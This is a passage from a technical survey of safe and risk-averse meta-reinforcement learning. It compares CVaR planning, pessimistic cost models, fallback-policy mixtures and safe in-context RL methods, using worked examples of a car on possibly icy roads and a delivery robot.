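Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR, here the average over the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of returns, to the total return in a BAMDP. In their example, an automated taxi can take a direct route through the city centre. This route is the fastest on average, but occasionally heavy traffic coincides with a run of red lights and the trip takes extremely long. The taxi can learn about the day's traffic as it drives, but it can't learn to predict the lights. Its return depends on both, so a policy that maximises the CVaR of the return guards against heavy traffic as well as unlucky lights.

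They prove that this CVaR equals the expected return in a game against an adversary. The adversary can make bad tasks more likely in the prior and bad transitions more likely within each task. Along any path, the product of these changes must not exceed $1/\alpha$. To play the game one step at a time, the planner adds a number $y$ to the information state, starting at $\alpha$. After each action, the adversary multiplies the probability of each next state $s'$ by a factor $\xi(s')$ between 0 and $1/y$, keeping the total probability at 1, and $y$ becomes $y\,\xi(s')$. In the notation used here,

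$$V(s,b,y) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \min_{\xi} \sum_{s'} \xi(s')\,P(s'|s,b,a)\,V\big(s',b',y\,\xi(s')\big) \Big].$$

The method limits bad returns and has no separate constraint on cost. The car's reward doesn't depend on skidding, so driving fast throughout has the best CVaR at every level. To make the method avoid skids, the designer has to penalize them in the reward.

Suppose each skid loses 20 points. Testing the road first earns 18 points if it is dry (probability 0.8), 9 if it is icy and the car doesn't skid (0.15), and −11 if it is icy and the car skids (0.05). At $\alpha = 0.5$, the adversary doubles the probabilities of the two icy outcomes, which lowers the probability of a dry road to 0.6. Testing is then worth $0.6 \times 18 + 0.3 \times 9 - 0.1 \times 11 = 12.4$, compared with 10 for always driving slowly and 8.4 for driving fast first, so the car tests the road. At $\alpha =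 0.2$, the adversary can make ice certain, which reduces the value of testing to 4, so the car drives slowly.

If the test at $\alpha = 0.5$ reveals ice, $y$ rises to 1. The adversary then has no budget left, so the car maximises its plain average reward from then on. It still drives slowly because of the penalty, but in general this agent can become less cautious after bad news, which is another case of time inconsistency.

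Solving the game is harder than solving the BAMDP because the adversary chooses from a continuous range of factors. Rigter and colleagues' algorithm, RA-BAMCP, uses tree search with nodes for the agent's choices, the adversary's choices and chance. The agent favours actions that might turn out well, and the adversary favours changes that might hurt the agent most. At each adversary node, the search starts with a few possible changes and adds more as it revisits the node, using a statistical model of the changes already tried to pick promising ones. The agent runs 100,000 simulations before its first action and 25,000 before each later one.

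RA-BAMCP was tested on two problems without physical danger. In a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can place a bet in each of six rounds. It doesn't know its chance of winning, which is usually high but occasionally very low. In the other problem, a car crosses a road network with four types of road whose travel times it has to learn. It receives a reward of 80 for arriving, minus the time taken. Each of the 2,000 test episodes used a new task drawn from the prior. The table gives the average return over the worst 3% of episodes, the worst 20% and all episodes.

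| What the agent maximises | Betting: worst 3% / worst 20% / all | Driving: worst 3% / worst 20% / all |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.00 / 17.07 / 59.36 | 5.56 / 21.46 / 50.16 |
| CVaR at 20% | 0.00 / 20.09 / 46.84 | 18.91 / 27.76 / 38.33 |
| CVaR at 3% | 9.98 / 10.00 / 10.00 | 23.51 / 25.41 / 29.56 |

Caution raised the bad returns in both problems but had a considerable downside. The driving agent that guarded against the worst 20% of returns raised their average by about 6 points but lowered its overall average by 12. The betting agent that guarded against the worst 3% ended with the 10 units it started with, the same as if it had never bet.

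Rigter and colleagues also tried a risk-averse planner that replaces the belief with a single average model. In the betting game at 3%, it lost all its money in the worst cases. The average chance of winning under the prior is 10/11, so the average model gives two losses in a row a probability below 1%. The real probability is 5%, because a first loss makes it likely that the game is unfavourable, and the chance of losing the next round rises to 55%. The average model treats each loss as independent, so it underestimates the risk that a bad task will cause repeated losses.

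RA-BAMCP does not scale far. It has to compute the posterior at every node of the tree, which rules out complicated priors. Planning one driving episode took three to four minutes. A policy trained by gradient descent for about ten hours did slightly better than RA-BAMCP on the driving problem at 3% (23.92) but worse at 20% (24.70).

*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) applies CVaR to tasks alone, computing the expected return in each task and then averaging over the worst fraction of tasks. The paper argues that this suits applications such as self-driving cars, where the system is nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information. The two versions of CVaR differ when $\alpha$ is small. If the car tests the road first, the worst 5% of all drives are the ones in which it skids, so the CVaR of its total skids is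 1. The CVaR over tasks is only 0.25, because it averages over whether the car skids during the test.

Their experiments give only weak support for it. In an option-pricing problem, the policy trained with CVaR was "overly cautious". A policy trained with a different risk-averse objective was also overly cautious at the mildest setting, but policies trained at stricter settings behaved almost like an ordinary risk-neutral policy. Stricter settings should make a policy more cautious, so noise in training may explain part of the result.

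*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023) proposes two meta-RL algorithms that maximise the CVaR of return over training tasks. Both improved CVaR on a navigation problem. On simulated robots with varying tasks, the one that optimises CVaR directly failed to learn, while the other, RoML, consistently made returns more robust. Neither algorithm includes a cost constraint.

### Pessimistic cost in learned models

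Robots with many sensors and joints need a learned model instead of an exact belief. The usual approach is to draw several models from an approximate posterior, or train an ensemble of networks on the same data, and then estimate cost from the worst predictions.

*Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) does this across tasks with a method called CASRL. The agent knows which states are unsafe, but the dynamics change at the start of each episode. An encoder turns the context into a distribution over a latent variable, and a network uses it to correct the predictions of a fixed model trained beforehand in a simulator. To choose an action, the agent proposes many action sequences and simulates each one repeatedly, up to 20 steps ahead. It subtracts a penalty, larger than any reward it could earn, whenever the estimated probability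 of an unsafe state exceeds a threshold. In the experiments the threshold is zero, so one unsafe simulation triggers the penalty. The agent then ranks the sequences by the CVaR of the penalised return, takes the first action of the best one and plans again. It also penalises violations predicted by the fixed model alone, because the learned correction is unreliable early in training.

Chen and colleagues tested CASRL on a pole that the agent has to swing upright and on a robot arm that feeds a patient without touching them. The lengths and masses in the pole problem varied by up to a factor of five, and the patient's head moved at a different speed in each episode. CASRL had higher returns and fewer violations than a MAML-based method. The extra check with the fixed model reduced violations further with little loss of return, but did not eliminate them. In the pole problem, most of the remaining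 violations occurred in tasks at the extremes of the parameter range, which pessimism is supposed to cover.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism, because no version of CASRL maximised the average instead of the CVaR. The simulations also have a weakness that the betting game exposed. As Chen and colleagues describe the procedure, each simulated step is drawn afresh from the averaged prediction, so one trajectory can mix several tasks. When danger builds up over many steps, this makes the simulations underestimate how often a trajectory stays in a bad task.

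LAMBDA and CERL apply pessimism to the unknown dynamics of a single environment. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, introduce LAMBDA, which learns a model from camera images and keeps an approximate posterior over the model's weights. It draws five models $p_1,\dots,p_5$ and solves

$$\max_\pi \; \max_{i} J_r(\pi,p_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{j} J_c(\pi,p_j) \le d.$$

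The reward comes from the most favourable model and the cost from the least favourable one, and these can be different models. Optimism about reward encourages the agent to try new behaviour, while pessimism about cost restricts what it tries.

LAMBDA was the only method that met the cost limit of 25 per episode on all six of Safety-Gym's navigation problems after training. It needed one to two million steps, while the model-free baselines trained for 10 million or more. It failed to learn one problem, in which the robot has to push a box. A version that averaged over the five models was less safe and got less reward, which is direct evidence for using the extremes. But this version removed optimism and pessimism together, so the test can't separate their effects. LAMBDA exceeded the limit during training, and its total cost was similar to that of the baselines.

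The maximum over five samples can also miss the worst case. If the belief assigns ice a probability of 0.2, all five samples are dry with probability $0.8^5 = 0.33$, and the cost estimate then leaves out the ice. Drawing at least one icy sample with 95% probability would take 14 samples, or 299 if the probability of ice were 1%.

CERL tries to keep the agent safe during training as well. As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, again take the highest cost over a set of models, this time from an ensemble, but replace the Lagrange multiplier with a barrier. Written for maximisation, the objective is

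$$J_r(\pi) + \eta \log\big(d - \max_j J_c(\pi,p_j)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive weight. The logarithm falls without bound as the pessimistic cost approaches the limit, so a policy that starts inside the limit gets pushed back before it crosses. On three Safety-Gym problems with extra obstacles, CERL stayed within the limit throughout training, while LAMBDA and a standard baseline took about 1.5 million steps to reach it. LAMBDA earned slightly more in one of the three. Both methods are pessimistic about cost, so the improvement in safety must come from something else, and As and colleagues mainly credit the optimiser. Its guarantee needs a safe initial policy and smoothness conditions that they say are hard to verify in practice.

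LAMBDA and CERL were trained separately on each problem. Their uncertainty shrinks over many episodes as they refit the model, whereas an agent in meta-testing has to narrow its belief within one episode. The LAMBDA and CERL results support using pessimistic cost estimates, but not the claim that such estimates keep an agent safe while it works out which task it is in.

A later method comes closer to a family of tasks. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, train a robot in many simulators with different physical parameters and then run it in the real world, which acts as the unknown task. They show that averaging the cost over simulators can underestimate the real cost. Their remedy is to add a penalty for disagreement:

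$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\,v(s,a),$$

where $v$ is the variance of the next state across several simulators, and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. On a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, policies trained on the average met the limit in simulation and greatly exceeded it in reality. SPiDR met it in both, with little or no loss of reward. Eight simulators were enough in the simulated tests.

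SPiDR's policy does not use context, so its pessimism never decreases. The penalty measures how much the tasks differ rather than how dangerous they are. Reading the noticeboard in the lobby does no harm, but $v$ would penalise it because its outcome depends on the task too.

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) builds on the idea behind CASRL for driving. An encoder infers a latent context, such as traffic density, from the first steps of an episode, and a forecaster predicts the contexts of later episodes. Each forecast comes with a set of plausible contexts whose size depends on past forecasting errors. A filter accepts an action only if a low estimate of the distance to other vehicles stays safe for every context in the set. In simulation, this substantially reduced collisions, including at levels of variation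 outside the training range, and it generally remained effective on road layouts not used in training. The forecast narrows the agent's belief about the task before it collects any data in a new episode, but only if successive tasks follow a pattern.

### When no action is admissible

Pessimism over a broad belief can rule out every action. On the ramp that ends in a fork, the stairwell is equally likely to be on either side. The worst half of the belief for steering left is the buildings with the stairwell on the left, and for steering right it is the rest. At $\alpha = 0.5$, both actions have a CVaR of one fall, so any limit below 1 rules out both, even though the robot is still rolling toward the fork.

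In this case, CASRL still returns a plan, because it treats violations as penalties and can choose the plan with the fewest. Tomashevskiy's filter switches to a conservative fallback action. For SPiDR, As and colleagues assume that some policy meets the penalised limit, and if none does, they recommend a better simulator or safe learning in the real environment. None of these methods helps a robot that has no safe action left, so a pessimistic agent has to plan ahead to avoid such states.

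Defenders of pessimism reply that the belief is broad only at the start. Suppose the car's initial belief in ice is 0.3 and it applies the CVaR limit of 0.1 at $\alpha = 0.5$ before each action, without randomising. The pessimistic weight of ice is 0.6, so the brake test has a CVaR of $0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15$, which exceeds the limit. Now suppose the tyres hum on 90% of slow steps on a dry road but only 50% on ice. After one hum, the belief in ice falls to $0.15/(0.15+0.63) = 0.19$ and the CVaR of the test falls to 0.096, so the car may use it. If the tyres do not hum, the belief rises to 0.68 and the car continues slowly.

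Theory supports this reply for agents that keep receiving data. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that judging a policy by the CVaR over the posterior underestimates its true value on average, and that the estimate converges to the true value over time. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, use a quantile of the posterior instead and find that the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ observations. Their agent starts pessimistic and later becomes more willing to try actions it has seldom taken. The $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate applies to learning transition probabilities from scratch. An agent that only has to tell a few known tasks apart can learn much faster, since each informative observation multiplies the odds between them. Song and colleagues distinguish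 their problem from safe exploration because they study the risk of acting on poor estimates and their method has no cost limit.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to constrained problems in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Their algorithm, SOOPER, adds a penalty for model uncertainty to the predicted cost and switches to a known safe policy when the total might exceed the budget. The best policy may be inadmissible at first, but under their assumptions the set of admissible policies grows as the model improves. On a real race car, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training, and its final policy earned roughly twice the reward of the safe policy it started from. SOOPER, too, learned one environment over many episodes.

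The reply holds only if admissible actions are informative, and driving slowly on the original road is not. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes a similar limit for an agent that uses only policies that are safe under every model still plausible. The agent can expand its set of policies to include the safe ones connected to where it started, but it can't discover safe policies that are separated from these by unsafe ones.

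## Starting from a policy that is safe in every task

When pessimism leaves an agent with no admissible action, Tomashevskiy's filter and SOOPER both switch to a conservative policy. Some researchers instead start from such a policy. The agent enters a new task with behaviour that is acceptable whatever the task turns out to be, and departs from it only as far as the evidence justifies.

There is a theoretical argument that an agent needs a safe policy to start from. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) notes that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can satisfy its constraints in every episode and also approach the best achievable reward, even in simple bandit problems. The usual assumption is that the agent already knows a policy that satisfies the constraint by some margin, which it can use in the first episodes, when it knows least about the costs.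 The standard example is doing nothing. For the car on the possibly icy road, the safe policy is to drive slowly.

### A safer first episode for PEARL

PEARL's training objective rewards the policy for doing well with latent values inferred from context. Nothing in it makes the first episode safe, when the latent value still comes from the prior. PEARL+, an extension from 2021, adds the missing term. Averaged over the training tasks, its policy maximises

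$$J_r(\pi, z) + \alpha\, J_r(\pi, z_0),$$

where $z$ comes from the encoder, $z_0$ comes from the prior, and $\alpha$ sets how much the first episode matters. PEARL+ also trains a second Q-network to estimate values under the prior. The original critic estimates the value of an action in a task that the agent has at least partly identified. Under the prior, the same latent value has to serve for every task, so the correct estimate is an average over all of them.

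The experiments covered two simulated robots and a driving problem. A two-legged walker has to match an unknown target speed, and a four-legged "ant" has to match an unknown speed and direction. An episode ends early if the robot enters an "unhealthy" pose, for example by falling. In the driving problem, a car has to merge onto a highway before its lane ends, and traffic speed and density vary between tasks. The table gives the rates of unhealthy poses or crashes by the number of context episodes the agent had already collected.

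| Episodes of context | Walker: PEARL / PEARL+ | Ant: PEARL / PEARL+ | Merging: PEARL / PEARL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7% / about 0 | 33.3% / about 0 | 27.5% / 0.04% |
| 1 | 2.9% / about 0 | about 0 / about 0 | 0.86% / about 0 |
| 3 | 0.7% / about 0 | about 0 / about 0 | 0.12% / about 0 |
| 5 | about 0 / about 0 | about 0 / about 0 | about 0 / about 0 |

Nearly all of PEARL's accidents happened before it had any context, which is the best evidence for concentrating on the first episode. PEARL+ prevented almost all of these accidents, and its return after adaptation was close to or better than PEARL's. It was also more robust than PEARL in the first episode when the distribution of tasks shifted. A MAML-based method still crashed in 19.7% of merges after five episodes.

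The added term accounts for most of the gain in safety. In a separate set of merging runs, PEARL crashed in 27.8% of first episodes, PEARL+ in 0.86%, and PEARL+ without the second Q-network in 0.74%. The second network mainly improved the return.

The weight $\alpha$ can be too small or too large. In the merging problem, the crash rate before adaptation was 37.5% with $\alpha = 0$, 35% with 0.01, 2.5% with 0.1 and 0.5% with 1. With $\alpha = 5$ it was about zero, but putting so much weight on a policy for all tasks kept the agent from adapting to any particular one, and it crashed in 11.8% of episodes *after* it had collected context.

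PEARL+ has no cost limit. It avoids accidents because the reward in all three problems includes a heavy penalty for them, and it averages that penalty over tasks. Suppose the car skids ten times when it drives fast on an icy road, each skid loses it 20 points, and it can't change its behaviour until the first drive is over. If one road in five is icy, driving fast is worth $20 - 20 \times 2 = -20$ on average and driving slowly is worth 10, so the car drives slowly. If only one road in a hundred is icy, driving fast is worth $20 - 20 \times 0.1 = 18$, so the car starts fast on every road, including the icy ones.

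### A fallback policy and a set of candidates

Ni and Kamgarpour require the starting policy to be safe in each task separately. They assume that some policy $\pi_s$ and some margin $\xi > 0$ exist such that

$$J_c^z(\pi_s) \le d - \xi \quad \text{for every task } z.$$

They call this the simultaneous Slater condition, after a standard optimisation condition that some solution must satisfy the constraints strictly. It is a joint feasibility condition, and $\pi_s$ is the fallback policy. With a limit of 0.1 skids, always driving slowly satisfies the condition with $\xi = 0.1$, because the car then never skids on either surface.

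During meta-training, the algorithm samples many tasks and reduces them to a covering set, chosen so that nearly every task in the family is close to some member of the set. Two tasks are close if they differ little in their rewards, costs, starting states and transition probabilities. To build the set, the algorithm repeatedly picks the task that is close to the largest number of tasks not yet covered. If the set might miss too much of the task distribution, the algorithm doubles the number of sampled tasks and starts again.

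The algorithm then computes a near-optimal candidate policy for each member of the covering set and records its expected reward and cost. It also trains one fallback policy that satisfies the constraint with a margin in every member. One way to train the fallback, from *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Zhu, 2025), is to improve the policy at each step in the task where it currently violates the constraint most.

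In a new task, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It chooses the candidate with the highest predicted reward.
2. At the start of each episode, it picks the candidate with probability $w$ and the fallback otherwise, and follows that policy to the end of the episode. At first $w = 0$.
3. It compares its average reward and cost since $w$ last changed with the averages that meta-training predicted for this mixture. If either is further off than chance and training error can explain, it discards the candidate, resets $w$ to 0 and returns to step 1.
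4. Once it has enough episodes to confirm the prediction, it raises $w$ and continues from step 3.

The agent can choose optimistically in step 1 because the fallback controls the risk. This optimism also makes the search efficient, because if the candidate with the highest predicted reward performs as predicted, no other remaining candidate is predicted to do better. With high probability, the agent never discards the candidate that suits the true task.

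The first increase in $w$ has to be safe even if the candidate is as bad as any policy could be. Let $v$ be the predicted margin of the fallback, and let $B$ be the most by which any policy could exceed the limit. By the end of the first round, the agent has enough data to be confident that the true margin is at least about $v/2$. The mixture is then safe if $(1-w)\,v/2 \ge wB$, which gives

$$w = \frac{v}{v + 2B}.$$

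For the car, $v = 0.1$. The worst policy skids ten times, so $B = 9.9$ and $w$ is about 0.005. The optimistic candidate is the policy for dry roads, which always drives fast, and the car may use it on one drive in 200.

After that, $w$ grows quickly with each round. If errors from meta-training are negligible, the update multiplies the odds of picking the candidate by 1.5 each round, so the car would reach even odds after about 13 rounds. But the rounds may be very long.

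### What the safety margin is worth

With high probability, every policy that the agent uses satisfies the constraint in the new task, including each mixture along the way. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the agent also learns a policy within about $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable reward from a number of observations of order

$$\frac{C}{\xi^2\,\varepsilon^2\,(1-\gamma)^5},$$

where $C$ is the number of small neighbourhoods needed to cover nearly all of the task distribution. Halving the margin $\xi$ quadruples the bound, and it also increases $C$ because the neighbourhoods have to be smaller.

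The benefit of meta-training depends on $C$. The best comparable bound for an agent that learns a single environment from scratch has $|S|^2|A|$ in place of $C$ and an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. In a grid with 49 cells and four actions, $|S|^2|A|$ is 9,604. $C$ can be much smaller than that if the tasks differ only in one number that is usually close to its mean. If the tasks vary uniformly in many ways, $C$ grows exponentially with the number of ways, and Ni and Kamgarpour concede that meta-training then helps little.

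They also prove that, for some families of tasks, no algorithm can improve on this formula by more than logarithmic factors. This lower bound applies to any algorithm that must return a near-optimal policy satisfying the constraint, even one that may try any action in any state and violate the constraint freely while it learns. In these families, the dependence on $\xi$ therefore comes from the requirement on the final policy, and exploring safely does not worsen the order of growth.

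"With high probability" includes the draw of the task. The guarantee holds with probability at least $1 - 26\delta - 9\delta \ln C$, and the covering set may miss up to a fraction $6\delta$ of tasks. With $\delta = 0.001$, that is 0.6%. If one road in 200 is icy, the covering set could leave out icy roads, and nobody would have checked the fallback on ice. Reducing $\delta$ requires many more tasks, since meta-training starts by sampling $\ln^2(\delta)/\delta^2$ of them, which is about 48 million for $\delta = 0.001$. The constants in such proofs are usually loose, so a designer could probably manage with far fewer. But a dangerous task can still be rare enough to escape the guarantee, as it can with an averaged limit.

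The formulas also require a lot of data in the new task. Applied literally to the car, with $\delta = 0.001$ and an allowance of 100 million drives, they require about 8.5 million slow drives before the first fast one. The number is this large because it grows with the square of the ratio between the ten skids that the worst policy could cause and the margin of 0.1.

If the road is icy, the car skids ten times on its first fast drive. An observer would know at once that the road was not dry, but the algorithm compares only averages over many episodes. At $w = 0.005$, the average is 0.05 skids per drive, while the prediction for a dry road is zero. The algorithm needs about 2.1 million drives to confirm so small a difference. Roughly 10,600 of these are fast, with ten skids each, and the average stays within the limit throughout.

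An agent that keeps a belief about the task would rule out a dry road after one skid. A designer could combine the two approaches, and Guan, Xue and colleagues do something similar in COSTA, which learns from recorded data. Its encoder learns to tell tasks apart by their safety constraints. In a new task, a safe exploration policy collects the first trajectories, and COSTA filters them before using them to infer the task. On simulated robots, COSTA balanced reward and safety better than several other methods. The approach works only if the safe policy's data reveals which task the agent is in, and driving slowly would not reveal whether the road is icy.

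### The gridworld experiment

Ni and Kamgarpour tested their algorithm in a seven-by-seven grid. The agent has to reach a goal, where it earns 10 at every step, and it incurs a cost of 10 each time it enters an unsafe cell. The limit on expected discounted cost is 1.5. The tasks differ only in how often a random move replaces the one the agent intended. The best policy takes a short route between two unsafe regions when this noise is low, and a longer route along the edge of the grid when it is high.

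The noise ranges from 0 to 0.5 but is close to 0.3 in most tasks. A policy that is safe at the highest noise is safe at every lower level, so the best policy for a noise of 0.5 serves as the fallback. On ten sampled tasks, Ni and Kamgarpour compared their algorithm with Xu and Zhu's method and with two safe algorithms that have no meta-training. All four started from the same fallback and stayed safe. The new algorithm's regret, meaning the total reward lost compared with the best policy, was about half that of the best of the other three.

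This supports the claim about learning speed. It is weaker evidence that the approach can handle an unknown danger, because the unsafe cells are in the same places in every task, a single number describes each task, and the designer knows in advance which task is the most dangerous. The noise also affects how the fallback moves, so the agent gets evidence about the task while it is still behaving safely.

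### One draw for a whole episode

The mixture keeps the expected cost within the limit in every task, which is a stronger guarantee than keeping the average across tasks within it. But the agent follows either the fallback or the candidate for each whole episode, so the cost can be concentrated in a few episodes. On an icy road, for example, the car has no skids on 199 drives and ten on the next.

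Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object to mixtures for this reason. They discuss a Lagrangian method that returns a policy drawn at random from all those it produced in training, but their objection also applies here, because the guarantee covers the average over the draw and the policy actually drawn may violate the constraint badly. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) makes the same objection for safety-critical settings. Both papers develop methods that return a single policy with its own guarantee.

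Mixtures remain in use because they make the safety argument simple. The expected cost of a mixture is the weighted average of the costs of its parts, so the designer can calculate it without a model of the new task. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also chooses between a known safe policy and a candidate at the start of each episode. In the first episode, the safe policy's probability is high enough to satisfy the limit even if the candidate has the highest possible cost. For the car, that means driving slowly on at least 99% of drives.

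The car could instead randomise at every step, driving fast with probability 0.01 each time. On ice this also gives 0.1 expected skids per drive, but ten skids in one drive become practically impossible. The chance of at least one skid rises from 1% to 9.6%. Randomising at every step is better if ten skids in one drive are worse than one skid in each of ten drives, which is probably true for a car that might leave the road. If a single skid ruins the car, randomising once per drive is safer.

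### Switching within the episode

SOOPER, the algorithm that Wendl and colleagues describe, lets the agent return to its fallback in the middle of an episode. The fallback here is a policy prior, which comes from a simulator or from recorded data and is safe but not very good. Before each step, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred to a forecast of the cost still to come. It takes the proposed action $a_t$ only if

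$$\sum_{k<t} \gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t\, \bar Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d,$$

and otherwise the policy prior acts. The forecast $\bar Q_c$, which includes the penalty for model uncertainty, assumes that the agent takes this one action and follows the policy prior from then on. An action can therefore be bold as long as the policy prior could still recover afterwards at an affordable cost.

The agent improves its own policy inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends wherever the rule would switch to the policy prior, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the policy prior would have earned from there. This encourages the agent to avoid the switch when it can safely do better, and it loses little reward by switching otherwise. A bonus for visiting uncertain states leads it to collect data that makes later forecasts less pessimistic.

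Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps expected cost within the limit in every episode. Their main assumption is that the policy prior satisfies the constraint in every model that is plausible at the start. This resembles joint feasibility, with plausible models in place of tasks. Because the prior may have to take over in any state, they also assume that its expected cost from any state is no higher than that of the best constrained policy. Ni and Kamgarpour don't need this second assumption because their fallback only starts at the beginning of an episode.

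The experiments test a fallback under more realistic conditions than the gridworld's. On five simulated control problems, Wendl and colleagues trained policy priors with one set of dynamics and then continued learning with another. SOOPER always stayed within the limit on all five, and it matched or outperformed every other method that did so. It also stayed within the limit when the agent saw only camera images, and when the policy prior came from two million recorded transitions instead of a simulator. On the real race car, which has to get past three tyres to reach its goal, the policy prior came from a simulator based on simple physics.

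What the agent can discover also depends on whether it switches policies within an episode or draws one at the start. If both surfaces are plausible, the pessimistic forecast is 1 skid for a fast step and 0.25 for the brake test. Both exceed the limit of 0.1, so a car that used SOOPER's rule would drive slowly on every trip. A car that used the mixture would eventually find out that a road is dry, because the mixture allows a few drives that would be unacceptable if made on every trip.

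### When no policy is safe in every task

This approach requires a policy that is safe in every task, and such a policy may not exist. Suppose two patients have the same symptoms, but one needs a drug that would harm the other. Giving the drug is dangerous in one task and withholding it is dangerous in the other, so even doing nothing is not safe in both.

The condition can fail badly, as it does for the robot on the ramp. Once the robot is rolling, a policy that steers left with probability $p$ makes it fall with probability $p$ if the stairwell is on the left and $1-p$ if it is on the right. One of these is always at least 0.5, so no policy can keep the probability of a fall below 0.5 in both kinds of building.

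A robot that first reads the floor plan, and remembers it, is safe in both tasks. But Ni and Kamgarpour consider only policies that choose an action from the current physical state. At the fork, the physical state is the same in both tasks, so no such policy can make the delivery safely in both, although a policy that acts on the information state can. Joint feasibility may therefore hold for agents that infer the task where it fails for agents without memory, and a belief-conditioned policy could serve as the fallback. The argument for the mixture's safety would still apply, since it depends only on the total cost of each episode.

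Even when a safe fallback exists, its margin $\xi$ may be very small. Adding a task to the family can reduce $\xi$ but never increase it. Suppose the designer adds roads with black ice, where even a slow drive causes 0.05 skids on average. The car's margin falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the bound on the number of observations at least quadruples. If a slow drive there caused 0.1 skids on average, the margin would be zero and the guarantee would no longer apply to any road, even dry ones.

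## Training caution into a sequence model, and checking its actions at run time

The robot on the ramp needs a memory to use the floor plan. RL² gave agents a memory, and larger sequence models can now remember much longer histories. One view is that a designer can train such a model to keep its costs within a limit and then let it act on its own. Another is that a trained model may still choose an action that exceeds that limit, so a shield should check each action at run time. One group at the University of Virginia developed the main methods for both approaches.

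### Adapting without changing any weights

In-context reinforcement learning trains a network on many tasks and then freezes its weights. In a new task, the network's behaviour changes only because its input grows. At step $t$ of episode $k$, it receives the current state and the history

$$H_t^k = (\tau_1,\dots,\tau_{k-1},\tau_k^t),$$

which contains every earlier episode in this task and the current episode so far. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, include costs in this history, so that the network can learn from a collision as well as from a reward. As in RL², any belief about the task is implicit in the network.

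The agent usually gets many episodes in the same task, with a fresh cost budget in each. In SafeDarkRoom, one of the benchmarks that Moeini and colleagues use, the agent moves around a nine-by-nine grid with a hidden goal and 25 hidden obstacles. It sees only its own position. Stepping on an obstacle costs 1, and reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. The agent has 50 episodes of up to 30 steps. With a budget of 1, it can step on one obstacle per episode, remember where it was and avoid it afterwards. This allows more mistakes than a single drive on a road that may be icy, but the agent still has to step on an obstacle to locate it.

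### SCARED: penalising only the excess

Moeini and colleagues want the agent to earn as much as possible over $K$ episodes while keeping the expected cost of each one within the limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G(\tau_k)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c(\tau_k)] \le d \;\text{ for every } k,$$

where $G$ and $G_c$ are the total reward and total cost of an episode. The first episode has the same limit as the last, so the agent can't make up for an expensive start by being careful later.

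The ordinary Lagrangian method needs a separate multiplier for each episode. If some training runs are short, the multipliers for later episodes get fewer updates, and this made training unstable. Using one multiplier for all episodes causes a different problem, because it also penalises cost in episodes that are already within the limit. The method that Moeini and colleagues propose, SCARED, uses one multiplier but applies it only to the excess. With $g_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c(\tau_k)] - d$ and $[x]_+ = \max(x,0)$, it alternates between two updates:

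$$\pi \leftarrow \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_k G(\tau_k)\Big] - \lambda \sum_k [g_k(\pi)]_+, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \big[\lambda + \eta \max_k g_k(\pi)\big]_+ .$$

The delivery robot with two corridors shows why this helps. Its best policy takes the short corridor one time in four, but under the ordinary penalty the robot always uses the same corridor unless $\lambda$ is exactly 1. Under SCARED's penalty, taking the short corridor with probability $p$ is worth $6 + 4p - \lambda[4p-1]_+$. This is highest at $p = 1/4$ for any $\lambda$ above 1, so $\lambda$ doesn't need an exact value. In optimisation theory, this is called an exact penalty. Assuming strong duality, Moeini and colleagues prove that any policy at which both updates stop is optimal and meets the limit in every episode, but they don't prove that training reaches such a policy.

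SCARED's implementation differs somewhat from the formula. It checks each recorded episode separately and, if the actual cost exceeded the limit, penalises the estimated future cost of the actions in that episode. But it adjusts $\lambda$ according to how far costs were above or below the limit on average across a batch of training tasks, so common harmless tasks can offset rare dangerous ones. Suppose one road in a hundred is icy, the limit is 0.1 skids, and the car skids once on each icy road and nowhere else. The average excess is $0.01 \times 0.9 - 0.99 \times 0.1 = -0.09$, so $\lambda$ falls and the penalty for skidding weakens, even though the car exceeds the limit on every icy road.

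The policy also receives the remaining budget as an input. The budget starts at the limit and falls by the cost of each step, much like the admissible cost in CBEETLE but without discounting. Training draws a new starting budget for each task, so the user can make the frozen network take more or less risk by changing that budget.

### Layouts that were rare in training

Two of the other benchmarks are continuous versions of SafeDarkRoom, in which the simulated robots Point and Car have no range sensors and must find a goal among hazards they can't see. In the remaining two, a HalfCheetah and a four-legged Ant incur costs for running above a speed limit that varies between tasks. All five benchmarks hide something about the danger itself, unlike the HalfCheetah experiments with ISDAC, where the speed limit was the same in every task.

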